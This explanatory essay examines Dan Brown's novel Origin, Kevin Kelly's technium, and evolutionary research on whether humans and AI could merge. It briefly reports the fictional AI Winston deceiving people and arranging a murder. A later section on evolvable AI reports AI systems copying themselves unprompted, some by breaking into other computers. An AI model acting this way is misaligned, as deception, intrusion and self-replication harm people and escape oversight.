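# Dan Brown's Origin on humanity merging with technology and the technium

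## What Kirsch predicts in the novel and how he argues for it

*Origin* is a 2017 thriller by the American novelist Dan Brown, the fifth of his books about Robert Langdon, a Harvard professor of religious symbols. The plot centers on a scientific announcement by Edmond Kirsch, a billionaire computer scientist and futurist who once studied under Langdon. Kirsch thinks he has answered the questions "Where do we come from?" and "Where are we going?" His answer to the second is that technology is absorbing the human species, and that within decades people will no longer be *Homo sapiens*. He calls what is absorbing us the "technium", a word Brown takes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who uses it more broadly.

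Kirsch is a militant atheist, and he stages the announcement as a show at the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, with a worldwide livestream. Luis Ávila, a former admiral acting on orders from a voice called the Regent, shoots him dead before he can reveal his discovery. Langdon and the museum's director, Ambra Vidal, then search for the 47-character password that will release a recording of the talk. Winston, an artificial intelligence that Kirsch built, guides them by headset and phone. The password is a line by William Blake, and they broadcast the recording to the world from Kirsch's laboratory in Barcelona.

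Langdon works out only afterwards that Winston was the Regent. Kirsch had pancreatic cancer and days to live, and Winston had calculated that a martyr's discovery would become the biggest story in the news. In *From Decline of the West to Dawn of Day*, a philosopher's reading of the novel, Zwart (2020) quotes the aim of an "astronomical audience" from page 381. Another philosopher, Bert Olivier, describes in *AI and the Sublime* how Winston impersonates people with power and money to hire killers and, when Langdon objects, replies that believers have no trouble with a God who let his own son die.

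The first half of the recording deals with the origin of life. Kirsch runs a high-speed software version of the 1953 Miller–Urey experiment, in which two chemists tried to re-create the conditions of the early Earth in glassware. DNA appears once he adds an idea from the real-life physicist Jeremy England, who argues that matter can organise itself into structures that are good at dissipating energy. Brown assures readers on page 3 that the science in the book is real, but England Lab's *Broader Impacts* includes a statement that England had no part in the novel and did not consent to the use of his name. According to *Jeremy England*, a 2021 profile from Phillips Exeter Academy, which both men attended, Brown told England about the character over lunch a month before publication. In *The Wall Street Journal*, England objected to a namesake whose only purpose in the story is to show that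 science has made God irrelevant, though he did not fault the science.

### From E-Wave to 2050

The second half of the recording is Kirsch's forecast. He had shown a preview to three religious leaders before the Bilbao event, and Zwart thinks this half was what upset them, because they had lived through plenty of scientific breakthroughs but the prospect of machines overwhelming humanity was new.

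Kirsch makes the forecast on E-Wave, a fictional quantum computer in the form of a bare metal cube ten feet square. Brown puts it in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, connected to the center's older machine, MareNostrum. The center and MareNostrum are real, and MareNostrum is in a former chapel. Doherty (2026), in *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches new quantum computer in former chapel*, reports that the center has since installed its third quantum computer in the chapel.

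In a column for Thought Leader, a South African opinion site, Olivier explains how the forecast works. Kirsch first loads E-Wave with measures of human evolution, namely brain size and intelligence (vocabulary, spatial recognition, long-term memory and processing speed). He projects the trend forward with "tweening", a technique from cartoon drawing. He then overlays a second simulation, which covers everything in today's world that might affect how human intelligence develops, such as culture, technology and new drugs. The result dismays him. He changes the programme several times but gets the same result each time.

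Zwart describes the chart the audience sees, which begins around 200,000 BC. Around 65,000 BC a thin blue bubble appears, representing humanity's impact on the planet, and it thickens until it takes up nearly the whole width of the screen. Then a black shape starts to form. It grows much faster than the blue did, and by 2050 it has swallowed the blue completely. The novel describes the sight as "deeply unsettling" (p. 405).

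Then Kirsch corrects the first impression. On a closer look, he says, the newcomer absorbs us and does not erase us. It is technology, which he ranks as a whole "seventh kingdom" of life, beside the six into which biologists often sort living things. Frederick and Reid, in *The Intersection of Transhumanism, Prognosis, and AI in Dan Brown’s Origin*, quote the passages that follow. On page 410 Kirsch brings in "obligate endosymbiosis", which he presents as a rare process in which two species that cannot survive apart fuse into one. On page 411 he applies it to us. Smartphones, hearing aids and most medicines now sit outside the body; "in fifty years" they will be so far inside it that the name *Homo sapiens* will no longer fit. He finishes by promising an age of plenty and saying a prayer for wisdom. (Page numbers vary between editions, but Zwart's agree with those of Frederick and Reid where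 both cite the same passage.)

Readers differ on how alarming this is. Psybertron's *Origin Where We're Headed* describes the outcome as unthreatening "except for its pace", which comes entirely from the chart.

Without the staging, the argument has four premises:

1. The simulation on E-Wave is a sound guide to the future.
2. Technology is a new kingdom of life.
3. Humans and technology are fusing into one species.
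4. The fusion will be good for us.

Kirsch gets the takeover and its date from the simulation. His claim about a seventh kingdom identifies what is taking over, and his claim about fusion makes the outcome a merger rather than an extinction. The last premise gives a reason to welcome the merger. Someone could reject the simulation and still believe in the merger, but would then have no reason to expect it by 2050 or to think it inevitable.

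### Is the simulation a sound guide?

In the animation technique called tweening, an artist draws a figure with its arm down and then with its arm up, and a computer draws the frames in between. This works because the artist has supplied the first and last frames. In the simplest version, the computer moves the arm from the first position to the last in equal steps, so the arm always stays between the two.

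Estimating a value between two measurements is called interpolation, and estimating one beyond them is called extrapolation. Forecasting is extrapolation, because there is no later measurement to constrain the estimate. Suppose a child is 110 cm tall at five and 140 cm at ten. Assuming equal growth each year gives 122 cm at seven, which is probably close, but the same rule gives 320 cm at forty. A method's success at interpolation is therefore little evidence that it will succeed at extrapolation.

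Kirsch can "tween", or fill in, the history from 200,000 BC to the present because skulls and tools give him known frames along the way. The part of the chart that matters is his forecast for 2050, which lies beyond the last known frame. His origin-of-life run is easier to check because DNA exists, so a run that never arrived at DNA would have to be wrong. Even there, he changed the programme until it arrived at DNA, which makes the success less impressive than it looks on stage.

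A separate problem is that growth with a ceiling can look almost the same at first as exponential growth. Zwart describes the black growth as exponential, and such growth looks unstoppable while it is happening. A share that starts at 1% and doubles each period passes 50% after about 5.6 periods. The right-hand column below instead follows the formula 25 / (1 + 24 × 2.15⁻ᵗ), where *t* is the number of periods. This share a little more than doubles at first but can never exceed 25%.

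| Period | Share that keeps doubling | Share that levels off at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 32% | 16% |
| 6 | 64% | 20% |

To the nearest whole percent, the first three readings are identical. The fourth differs by one point, which is too small to detect in any real measurement of something as vague as "impact". Two periods later, one share is twice the other. The left-hand column cannot double again, because that would give 128%, and a share cannot exceed 100%.

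Technology may well follow the left-hand column, but the early readings alone can't show that it will. A forecaster also needs an account of what drives the growth and what could limit it. Kirsch addresses only what drives it. In a passage that Frederick and Reid quote from page 409, he says that each new technology becomes a tool for making others. That is a decent reason to expect growth to compound, and it is probably his best argument for the simulation. But it doesn't show where the ceiling is, and growth compounds early on in both columns.

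Kirsch treats getting the same picture on repeated runs as confirmation. Repetition does show that the result survives the particular changes he made. But if every version of the programme assumes that technology will go on growing at its recent rate, every version will end in the same black picture, and more runs would add nothing. A quantum computer does not help either, because it only works out the consequences of the assumptions faster and does not make the assumptions any better.

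Kevin Kelly, from whom Kirsch takes the word "technium", makes a related point in an essay against "thinkism", his term for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments. He grants that a computer can run a simulated cell many times faster than a living one, but says that testing and proving the model still has to happen in calendar time. Kelly is writing about laboratory science, where researchers can repeat an experiment. A forecast for the whole species is harder to test, because E-Wave can simulate the years to 2050 in an afternoon, but the only full test of the result is to wait. Kirsch could have run a partial test by giving the machine only what people knew in 1900 and having it predict the year 2000. An accurate prediction would not have proved the forecast for 2050, but it would have been evidence that rerunning the simulation cannot provide.

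All of this assumes that the chart measures something, but it is hard to say what. The inputs Olivier lists are traits of human minds, and technology has no brain size to compare with ours. The blue bubble stands for impact, which could mean energy use, land use, or the weight of living and manufactured things. It could also mean who makes the decisions, since Kirsch expects machines like Winston to make them soon. Each of these measures would give a different curve, and there is no reason they should all cross in the same year.

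The chart also treats influence as a fixed quantity, so whatever technology gains, humanity loses. Yet people came to dominate the planet by using technology, and it is unclear whether a farmer ploughing a field with a tractor counts as blue or black. Fire, ploughs and ships seem to count as blue, since the black shape appears only after the blue has nearly filled the screen. At some point Kirsch must start counting tools as a rival to the people who use them, and that change may explain a good part of the black shape's sudden appearance. A person with a computer chip in the brain belongs in both colours, so if Kirsch is right that humanity will merge with technology, the two shares stop making sense just as the chart reaches its climax.

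Kirsch's date of 2050 depends heavily on technology's growth rate, which nobody has measured. Suppose technology held 1% of the chart in 2017, when the novel came out. It would have to double about every five years to fill the chart by 2050. If it doubled every seven and a half years instead, it would fill the chart around 2067, 17 years later.

Kirsch expects our devices to be inside our bodies fifty years after the novel's publication, in 2067, yet his chart shows technology swallowing humanity seventeen years earlier, in 2050. The dates are compatible if the black shape represents power, with machines dominating by 2050 while still outside us and the physical merger following later. But then the event of 2050 is a takeover, the reading Kirsch tells his audience to give up. If the black shape represents merger, his own account of the devices makes 2050 too early. Olivier's column places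 the merger around 2050, so at least one careful reader has treated the two dates as one.

"Fifty years" may just be a round number chosen for the stage. The talk published as Queen Mary University of London's *Out of the comfort zone* (2018) likens Kirsch's lecture to an enlarged TED talk, and it would be pedantic to hold him to an exact year in that setting. But 2050 must then be read just as loosely, and without a firm date the simulation adds very little to his case. It also does not show whether humanity is absorbed or goes extinct, because a black shape covering a blue one looks the same either way. Kirsch bases the absorption on his biological claims about a seventh kingdom and the fusion of species, for which E-Wave provides no evidence.

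## Kevin Kelly's technium and whether technology is a kingdom of life

Ten years before Kirsch announced a seventh kingdom, Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine, proposed the idea in an essay for the website Edge, *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007). He defended it at length in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010).

Kelly uses "technium" to mean all technology as one connected system. He says he coined the word reluctantly, because the existing ones were too narrow. "Technology" can mean a single method or gadget, and "culture" leaves out how inventions lead to more inventions. His technium includes art, law, software, philosophical ideas and social institutions as well as hardware, so a Shakespeare sonnet belongs to it as much as a search engine does. He writes that people can patent a technology, but the technium includes the patent system itself. Its parts also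 depend on one another. Making a hammer requires a saw to cut the handle, and making a saw requires a hammer to beat out the blade.

Kelly thinks a system this dense acquires tendencies that none of its makers chose, which he calls its "urges" or "wants". In a 2010 talk with Joanne Myers at the Carnegie Council, he compared them to a plant leaning toward light. He doesn't mean that the system is conscious. The book lists five marks of autonomy: self-repair, self-defense, self-maintenance, control over goals, and self-improvement. Kelly admits that no technology has all of them. A communications network can repair itself but can't reproduce, and a computer virus reproduces but doesn't improve itself.

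Kelly's evidence is uneven. His most vivid example is PR2, a robot that the company Willow Garage built to find a power socket and plug itself in. When Kelly stood in its way, he felt he could see it wanting power. But engineers had programmed it to look for sockets, so any want it had came from them. He is less convincing when he writes that the technium is "whispering to itself". His evidence is that researchers couldn't trace a few percent of the altered bits in network traffic to any cause, which doesn't show that the technium is communicating with itself.

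Kelly traces these tendencies in technology back to the Big Bang. Disorder, or entropy, increases in the universe as a whole, but in some places order builds up for a while, as it does in galaxies, planets, living things and minds. Kelly sees technology as the latest product of this build-up. In 2007 he called such systems "extropic", and in the book he writes of "exotropy", his respelling of a word he credits to the philosopher Max More. The idea closely resembles the one Kirsch takes from Jeremy England to explain the origin of life.

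Kelly concedes that nobody has a useful measure of exotropy for things as complicated as brains or books. The closest he comes is power density, the energy that flows through each gram of a thing every second, for which he uses a chart by the physicist Eric Chaisson. The sun's power density is surprisingly low, about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, because the sun is so heavy. A 70 kg person giving off 100 watts comes to about 1.4 watts per kilogram, and a computer chip far exceeds both. But a 1,000-watt toaster weighing 1.5 kg comes to about 670, more than four hundred times the figure for a person. Power density does rise from stars to animals to machines, but it can't be a good measure of order, or of anything lifelike, if it ranks a toaster so far above a person.

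In the 2007 essay, Kelly counts six kingdoms of living things, observes that technology came out of one of them, the animals, and suggests thinking of it as a seventh. The book's longer argument builds on the work of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who divided the history of life into eight major changes in how living things organise information, from the first populations of self-copying molecules to human language. Kelly adds five more: writing, printing, the scientific method, mass production and global communication. Because his additions begin where the biologists stopped, he treats the whole sequence as one process and technology as its newest kingdom.

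The continuity is plausible, but it doesn't make technology a kingdom. The eight changes include colonies and language, yet bees that live in colonies and people who talk are still animals. If those changes didn't require a new kingdom, it is hard to see why printing should.

Kelly also describes the technium as humanity's child. In 2007 he wrote that it will one day leave home but will always be part of us. Parents can't foresee every situation a grown child will meet, so they instil values and then give up control. To do the same with technology, people would have to know what they want, learn to build guidance into large systems, and accept the risk of letting go. He thinks the hardest part is knowing what we want, because technology keeps unsettling our idea of what a human being is.

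### What the novel changes

Brown credits Kelly by name in *Origin*. As Langdon watches the recording, he recognises the seventh kingdom because he recently heard about it in a TED talk by Kelly. Kirsch says that many people before him predicted a kingdom of technology, but he doesn't name them, and he claims only the model of where it leads as his own. Kelly doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the novel.

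Kirsch's technium is narrower than Kelly's. Brown writes that it includes all of technology, but nearly every example is a device: fax machines, iPhones, typewriters, cameras. The exception is the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Kirsch praises for going digital. Kelly would have counted it even as a set of printed books. This narrower selection makes technology look separate from us. A collection of gadgets might seem like another species, but Kelly's technium also includes courts, sonnets and languages. It is hard to picture it absorbing humanity when it already contains so much of what humans do.

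The two also disagree about extinction. In Kirsch's account, machines are subject to survival of the fittest, and fax machines, typewriters and steam engines have died out. Kelly thinks that technologies, unlike species, almost never die out. About 5,000 hobbyists in the United States still chip stone arrowheads by hand, making over a million points a year. When a historian offered him the steam car as a counterexample, he found people making new parts for Stanley steamers. He then took a page of farm tools from an 1894–95 Montgomery Ward mail-order catalog and found a newly made version of every item for sale online. The best exception he can find is the Inca system of keeping accounts in knotted string, which nobody now knows how to use.

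Kelly is right about steam, but his general claim depends on what counts as one technology. He treats all leather boots as the same technology, whatever their styling, and at that level of generality very little could ever disappear. Elsewhere in the book he calls technologies the most ephemeral species on Earth, because many digital ones don't outlast a mayfly. No fact of nature determines whether the "species" is the telephone, which is still here, or a particular model of phone, which is gone in a few years.

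Kirsch's argument can survive this, because selection only requires some designs to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the others disappear completely. But the arrowheads do show a difference between tools and organisms. Anyone who wants to can revive the craft of making arrowheads because the instructions are in people's memories and books, whereas the instructions for making a dodo were in the dodos themselves.

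Brown's larger departure from Kelly is in the outcome he imagines. Kelly compares technology to a child that grows up and becomes independent, while Kirsch predicts that it will merge with humanity. Kelly worried in 2007 about the opposite of a merger, that people might remodel themselves into several species. He also regards detailed predictions as wrong by default. He wanted a theory of technology's general direction and doubted that he could produce one, whereas Kirsch gives a date for the merger.

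### Could technology be a kingdom?

A kingdom is one of the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, and the number of kingdoms is partly a matter of convention. Kelly cites the biologist Lynn Margulis for "roughly six", but she was the best-known advocate of five: bacteria, protoctists (mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus, plus algae), fungi, plants and animals. Biologists usually reach six by splitting the bacteria in two, because Carl Woese and George Fox showed in 1977 that the archaea are a separate line of descent. Kirsch's screen shows those six. In 2015, two years before the novel came out, Michael Ruggiero and colleagues published a classification with seven kingdoms, which kept the archaea separate and also divided the protists into protozoa and chromists, a group that includes diatoms and brown algae. By that count, technology would be the eighth kingdom.

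Membership in a kingdom is less arbitrary than the number of kingdoms, because a kingdom's members are related by descent. Biologists once classified slime moulds as fungi but moved them after learning that they had a different ancestry. Biologists also do not group bats, birds and bees into a kingdom of flying things, because each group evolved flight separately.

Technology fails this test on Kelly's own account. He counts birds' nests, beaver dams and the gardens of leaf-cutter ants as technology, along with everything people make, and these things did not all descend from one ancestral piece of technology. Restricting the kingdom to human products doesn't help much, because the first canoe did not descend from the first cooking pot, and having human makers does not give them a common ancestor.

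Descent is hard to trace even within one family of objects. Niles Eldredge, a paleontologist who studies trilobites, used his methods for studying fossils to compare 17 traits across his collection of 500 cornets. Kelly reports that the cornets, like the trilobites, changed in steps. But their family tree was full of cross-links because makers borrowed features from other lines and revived long-abandoned ones, whereas an animal gets nearly all its inherited traits from its parents.

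A defender of Kelly could reply that bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours and are still classed in a kingdom. That is a fair answer to the objection about cross-links, but it doesn't address copying. A bacterium that picks up a foreign gene still divides using its own machinery, whereas people and factories make phones. Viruses are the nearest natural case, since they need a host cell to copy them, but they are left out of the usual lists of kingdoms and virologists rank them in a separate system. Machines that built copies of themselves without human help would weaken this objection. But they would start a new line of descent, and typewriters and sonnets would still be unrelated.

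Brown partly concedes the point by describing the seventh kingdom as one of "nonliving species" that evolve almost as if they were alive. A kingdom of life with lifeless members is a contradiction if taken literally, but it works as an analogy. Kelly introduced the idea in 2007 as "one way to think of the technium", though he is bolder in his book.

The analogy is useful for seeing how designs vary and spread, how inventions depend on one another, and how each becomes material for the next. But Kirsch's argument also depends on technology competing for room and occasionally fusing, as organisms do. Phones may resemble organisms in how their designs change without doing either. Kelly drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison, arguing that technology is at home with the other kingdoms and can live in harmony with nature in the long run, except that it keeps destroying the habitats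 of other species.

### Nye's objections and the problem of inevitability

David Nye, a historian of technology, reviewed the book for *American Scientist* in 2011 and concluded that the technium doesn't exist. He argues that a concept that includes almost everything can't define anything, and that tools have no wants and lie inert until somebody decides to use them. Kelly lists thirteen things that technology wants, including efficiency, complexity, beauty and freedom, and Nye asks why it shouldn't equally want to dominate human beings.

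Kelly's comparison with a plant partly answers this. If wanting light only means leaning toward it, a system can want things without having a mind, and the fact that a single hammer is inert is little evidence about the whole system. But Kelly then has to work out what technology wants from history, which includes the poisons and weapons of mass destruction that Nye mentions. The plant comparison doesn't explain why he counts beauty among those wants but not destruction.

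Nye's practical worry is that regulation has little point if technology follows a fixed course. His evidence that it doesn't is Japan, where people took up the gun and then gave it up for several centuries. Kelly had already answered this worry in the book, writing that nobody can stop new technologies from evolving, "but the character of each technology is up to us" (quoted on organism.earth). His example at the Carnegie Council was DDT, which does terrible damage when farmers spray it over cotton fields but saves lives when people use it around houses against malaria. Allowing it in houses and banning it from fields takes the kind of regulation Nye has in mind, so he and Kelly are closer here than the review suggests.

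The same answer, that we can choose the character of each technology, works less well against the book's reviewer in Bookforum, who complains that a preordained path "seems to relieve us of political responsibility". In the reviewer's summary, the internet was inevitable but the iPhone was not, so people may perfect their phones while having fewer choices about how to remake society. Societies may also want to decide whether to build a technology at all, and Kelly thinks that in the long run they can't. Joseph Reagle (2010), in a blog post also titled *What Technology Wants*, adds that Kelly barely engages with decades of scholarship on determinism, the view that technology drives social change along a set course. The case for inevitability is therefore weaker than it should be in a book this long.

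### Kelly on the singularity and AI

Kelly believes in a self-propelling technium but not in the singularity, a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to foresee the results. Socrates titled a 2010 podcast interview with him *Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity*. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports his current reasoning, which is that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Language was one, he says, and nobody announced it at the time. He adds that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before liftoff, so the AI singularity will always seem to be about to happen.

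The mathematics supports him. A quantity that doubles every five years quadruples in ten, whichever year one starts from. Where the curve seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart that begins in 200,000 BC, as Kirsch's does, almost any fast growth in recent centuries would look like an explosion.

Kelly told Gilman that it seems silly to expect AI to bring either heaven or extinction with nothing in between. He expects "protopia", his word for slow, uneven improvement that brings new problems at every step.

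Kelly's essays from late 2026 extend the technium to AI. In *Swarm Intelligence*, from October, he thinks "one huge AI in the sky" is unlikely fifty years from now. He expects huge numbers of small, specialised AIs that depend on one another, like the species on a coral reef, and he thinks people will barely notice them. No company or government could control the whole, and it might collapse suddenly if its parts were too tightly or too loosely connected. Winston, who plans everything alone, is closer to the single huge AI that Kelly thinks unlikely. In *New Units of Knowledge*, from November, Kelly adds that AIs will always have limits and costs, so they will specialise and hire one another.

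Some of this is hope. In another October essay, *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly grants that only a few organisations can afford to build the best models today, and says he would much prefer a billion AIs running the world to three or four. He estimates that the cost of a given capability halves every six or seven months, so he expects people to own models as good as today's best within a few years. But the large companies' models will also improve over those years. Kelly answers that an older model will be good enough for 99% of what people need, which may be true of their daily chores but doesn't settle who holds power.

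He has also changed his mind about how much people should control technology. In 2007 he wanted to train it like a child and then release it, but in *Swarm Intelligence* he compares managing AI to gardening, with fences, permissions and "constant intervention". One reason may be that he now expects people to understand less of what they use. In 2010 he thought there was only a remote chance that everyday technology would become too complex for any one person to comprehend. In *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, Cooperman (2023) asked him by email whether he still thought so, and he replied that things were heading toward that level of complexity.

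## Whether humans and technology could fuse into one organism

Kirsch's chart shows a takeover, and he uses biology to explain why it should end in a merger. He names obligate endosymbiosis as the mechanism and presents it as a rare reversal of the usual pattern, in which one species splits into two. In a passage that Frederick and Reid quote from page 411, he concludes that people are becoming "a hybrid species".

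### How two cells became one

Organisms have fused before, and every human cell descends from such a fusion. Between one and a half and two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a separate line of descent. Either the archaeon swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded it. The bacterium's descendants divided along with their host and became mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy. They lost most of their genes, some of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left and can't live on their own.

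Kirsch's definition of obligate endosymbiosis isn't quite right. Endosymbiosis is one organism living inside another, and it is obligate if at least one of them can't survive without the other. This relationship can last indefinitely without the two fusing. Aphids, for example, depend on a bacterium called *Buchnera*, which lives inside them and makes nutrients that plant sap lacks. The two have lived together for well over 100 million years, and biologists still class them as separate species. A merger that produces a new kind of organism is usually called symbiogenesis. *Symbiogenesis*, a panel text in the University of Montana's online archive, distinguishes the two terms in this way.

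Kirsch also reverses the order of events. He says that two species first become unable to live apart and then fuse, but the ancestors of the complex cell could each live alone when they met and grew dependent on each other afterwards. This correction helps his argument a little, because a fusion could then begin before people strictly need their devices.

Speed is a bigger problem for Kirsch, who allows fifty years for the fusion. Tau Zero's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes how researchers in 2024 reclassified a bacterium inside a marine alga as part of the alga's cell. The bacterium divides in step with its host and imports proteins that the host makes. Their partnership is about ninety million years old, which is young compared with mitochondria. Technology changes much faster than bacteria do, so the comparison doesn't refute Kirsch, but endosymbiosis offers no precedent for his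 timetable.

Kirsch's analogy also implies that humanity is absorbing technology, the opposite of what he claims. When the complex cell evolved, the partner that moved inside the other lost its independence and became the mitochondrion. In Kirsch's forecast, phones and hearing aids move inside us, which makes them the counterpart of the mitochondria and us the host.

### What counts as one individual

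Kirsch never asks whether the combination of human and machine would reproduce. For evolutionary biologists this is the main question, because an evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection can act on it. Honeybee colonies qualify, since they differ from one another and produce daughter colonies that resemble them through descent from the same queen. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), human societies don't qualify. One society can displace another, as grey squirrels have displaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it doesn't produce offspring societies that resemble it.

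Smaller individuals have occasionally joined to form a larger one in the history of life. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes into complex cells, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions in individuality. Kelly based his case for a seventh kingdom on a broader list of major changes, which also includes new ways of storing information. He added writing and printing to that list, which changed how people store information but did not produce a new individual.

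Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that people and AI could make such a transition. The difficulty is explaining how a combination can begin to reproduce as a unit before selection has shaped it to. His answer is "ecological scaffolding", in which outside conditions make a group reproduce until it can do so by itself.

An experiment in his 2023 paper illustrates the idea. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled sixty wells of a plastic plate with equal mixtures of a red and a green strain of the same bacterium. Every two days they discarded thirty of the communities and used samples from each of the other thirty to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow,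 both strains persisted. The communities could not reproduce on their own, but the experimenters reproduced them, and selection among communities outweighed the green strain's faster growth.

Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and their devices. It would require everyone to carry an AI device and every child to receive a new one loaded with whatever the parents' devices had learned. Each pair of person and device would then differ from other pairs and have offspring that resembled it. Selection could act on the pair without anyone putting a machine in the body or the genes.

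The experiment shows that an outside rule can hold a partnership together, but his expectation that the partners would then come to need each other rests mainly on mathematical models. Time is also a problem. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks. At one 25-year human generation per round, the same process would take 875 years, and Kirsch's fifty years allow for only two generations. The device's half of the partnership could change faster because a device can learn within a lifetime, but humans would still evolve one generation at a time.

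### Rainey's three routes

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier brought the idea to a wider audience in the journal *PNAS*. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of their article, in which they imagine an AI system spread through the world's institutions that doesn't reproduce but learns from people and shapes them in turn. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early signs. AI already influences whom people choose as partners and which careers are open to them. People train it, it changes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it to remember and decide. Eventually, AI might serve as the information hub while humans supply energy and offspring.

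This is closer to "absorption" than anything in Kirsch's list of gadgets. But influence and dependence are not reproduction, and a system that never reproduces can't have offspring jointly with us. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, deals with this gap by separating three routes:

1. **Lasting AI that doesn't reproduce.** Companies retrain and update it, and it changes which people do well, but only the people have offspring.
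2. **AI that evolves independently.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete, and then form partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did.
3. **AI that children inherit.** Custom or law ensures that each child receives an AI derived from the parents' own, as in Rainey's example of the devices.

The human–AI combination can reproduce, and so be selected as a whole, only if the AI evolves independently or children inherit it. AI that lasts but doesn't reproduce can at most create conditions that favour such a change. This is awkward for the 2025 article, which centers on such a system.

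Rainey has grown more cautious as well. In 2023 he called transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable", although the editors' paper in that journal issue, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, described this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the new paper doesn't predict a merger and only clarifies how biologists could recognise one. The institute scheduled a workshop on the subject for November 2026 in Plön.

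Rainey uses "autogenic" for a transition in which a lineage produces the new component itself. This describes technology much better than Kirsch's mechanism, endosymbiosis, which requires two species. Technology was never a separate, free-living species. Rainey's best evidence that a lineage can give rise to a second one from within is transmissible cancer. One tumour spreads among dogs and another among Tasmanian devils. Each began with the cells of a single animal and has since evolved as a separate lineage.

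Those cancers still harm their hosts, so they are evidence of separation rather than merger. As evidence of merger, Rainey cites laboratory bacteria in which mutant cells that had exploited a group became its means of reproduction. But those mutants were living cells of the same kind as the rest of the group, and nobody knows of an artefact that has joined its maker's line of descent.

### Could AI evolve, or pass from parent to child?

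Biologists and philosophers are already debating whether AI could evolve independently. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* gives the abstract of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Szathmáry is one of the two biologists whose list of major changes Kelly extended. The three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the systems spread and compete without human control.

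The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how near the second scenario is. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that today's AI is domesticated and that a model in use has no stake in its own survival, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accept that this copying did not evolve. The copying supplies reproduction, but a Darwinian process would also need copies that differ in ways they pass on and that compete without people choosing the winners.

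Even if Müller and his colleagues are right about the danger, that doesn't support the merger Kirsch promises. An independent lineage can become a partner, but it can also become a parasite or a rival. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. Evidence that AI is starting to evolve independently might well count against Kirsch.

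Inheritance alone does not seem enough to make humans and technology one organism. Rainey observes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data, and that even a child with a new phone often gets the family's subscriptions. But children learn their first language from their parents more reliably than they receive anything on a phone, and Rainey classes language with the tools that change human evolution without creating a new individual. A good reason for excluding language is that whole populations share it, so families differ too little in it for selection to favour one family's combination of people and language over another's.

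The same reason counts against humans fusing with AI as people use it now. Millions of families use the same few models, and companies replace those models for everybody at once. A child born today will grow up to use whatever assistant is on sale in 2045, regardless of which one the parents used. The parents' stored conversations and preferences might be passed on, but selection could act on them only if they had a lasting effect on how many children people have.

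Businesses may be better candidates than families. Rainey suggests that if an AI system held a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, the owners could copy it into a new branch and hire new people to work with it, producing a descendant company that resembles the first. Schönfeldt develops a similar idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, and no government would need to regulate childhood. But the new individual would be the company. Its employees would be hired rather than born into it, and would still be *Homo sapiens* if they resigned.

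### Four hard cases

Kirsch judges a merger by whether technology is inside the body and whether we can live without it. In the evolutionary theory, the criterion is inheritance, and the two approaches rank familiar things differently.

| | Is it inside the body? | Do we depend on it? | Do children inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Yes | Completely | Yes, from the mother |
| Gut bacterium | Yes | Partly | Some come from the mother, others from food and other people |
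| Cochlear implant | Partly | For hearing | No |
| Smartphone | No | For many daily tasks | Sometimes its contents |

Mitochondria meet all the criteria. Gut bacteria live inside us and help keep us healthy, but Rainey doesn't think that is enough for people and their bacteria to evolve as units. They would, he writes, if babies got all their gut bacteria from their mothers and never acquired others. In real life, people keep picking up new bacteria, which weakens the resemblance between parent and child, much as software updates do on a phone.

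A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve. By Kirsch's standard, it is much closer to fusing with humans than a phone is, because surgeons put part of it inside the head. But children are not born with their parents' implants, whereas a parent can copy a phone's contents for a child in minutes. Implanting the phone would not make those contents any more heritable.

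Dependence is also a weaker sign of fusion than Kirsch thinks. Eight billion people couldn't survive without farming tools, and the tools wouldn't exist without people. Humans and wheat depend on each other too, yet nobody concludes that they are turning into one species. Billions of people rely on wheat and take it into their bodies by eating it, and modern wheat needs farmers to sow it.

Rainey also considers the hammer, since hammers affect their users' survival and their designs change over time. He admits that the resemblance to AI is striking, but he treats AI differently because it learns from its user and responds at once. This difference matters only if what the device learns reaches the next generation. An AI that learned a great deal about its owner but was erased when the owner died would be no better a candidate than the hammer.

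### Implants, nanobots and edited genes

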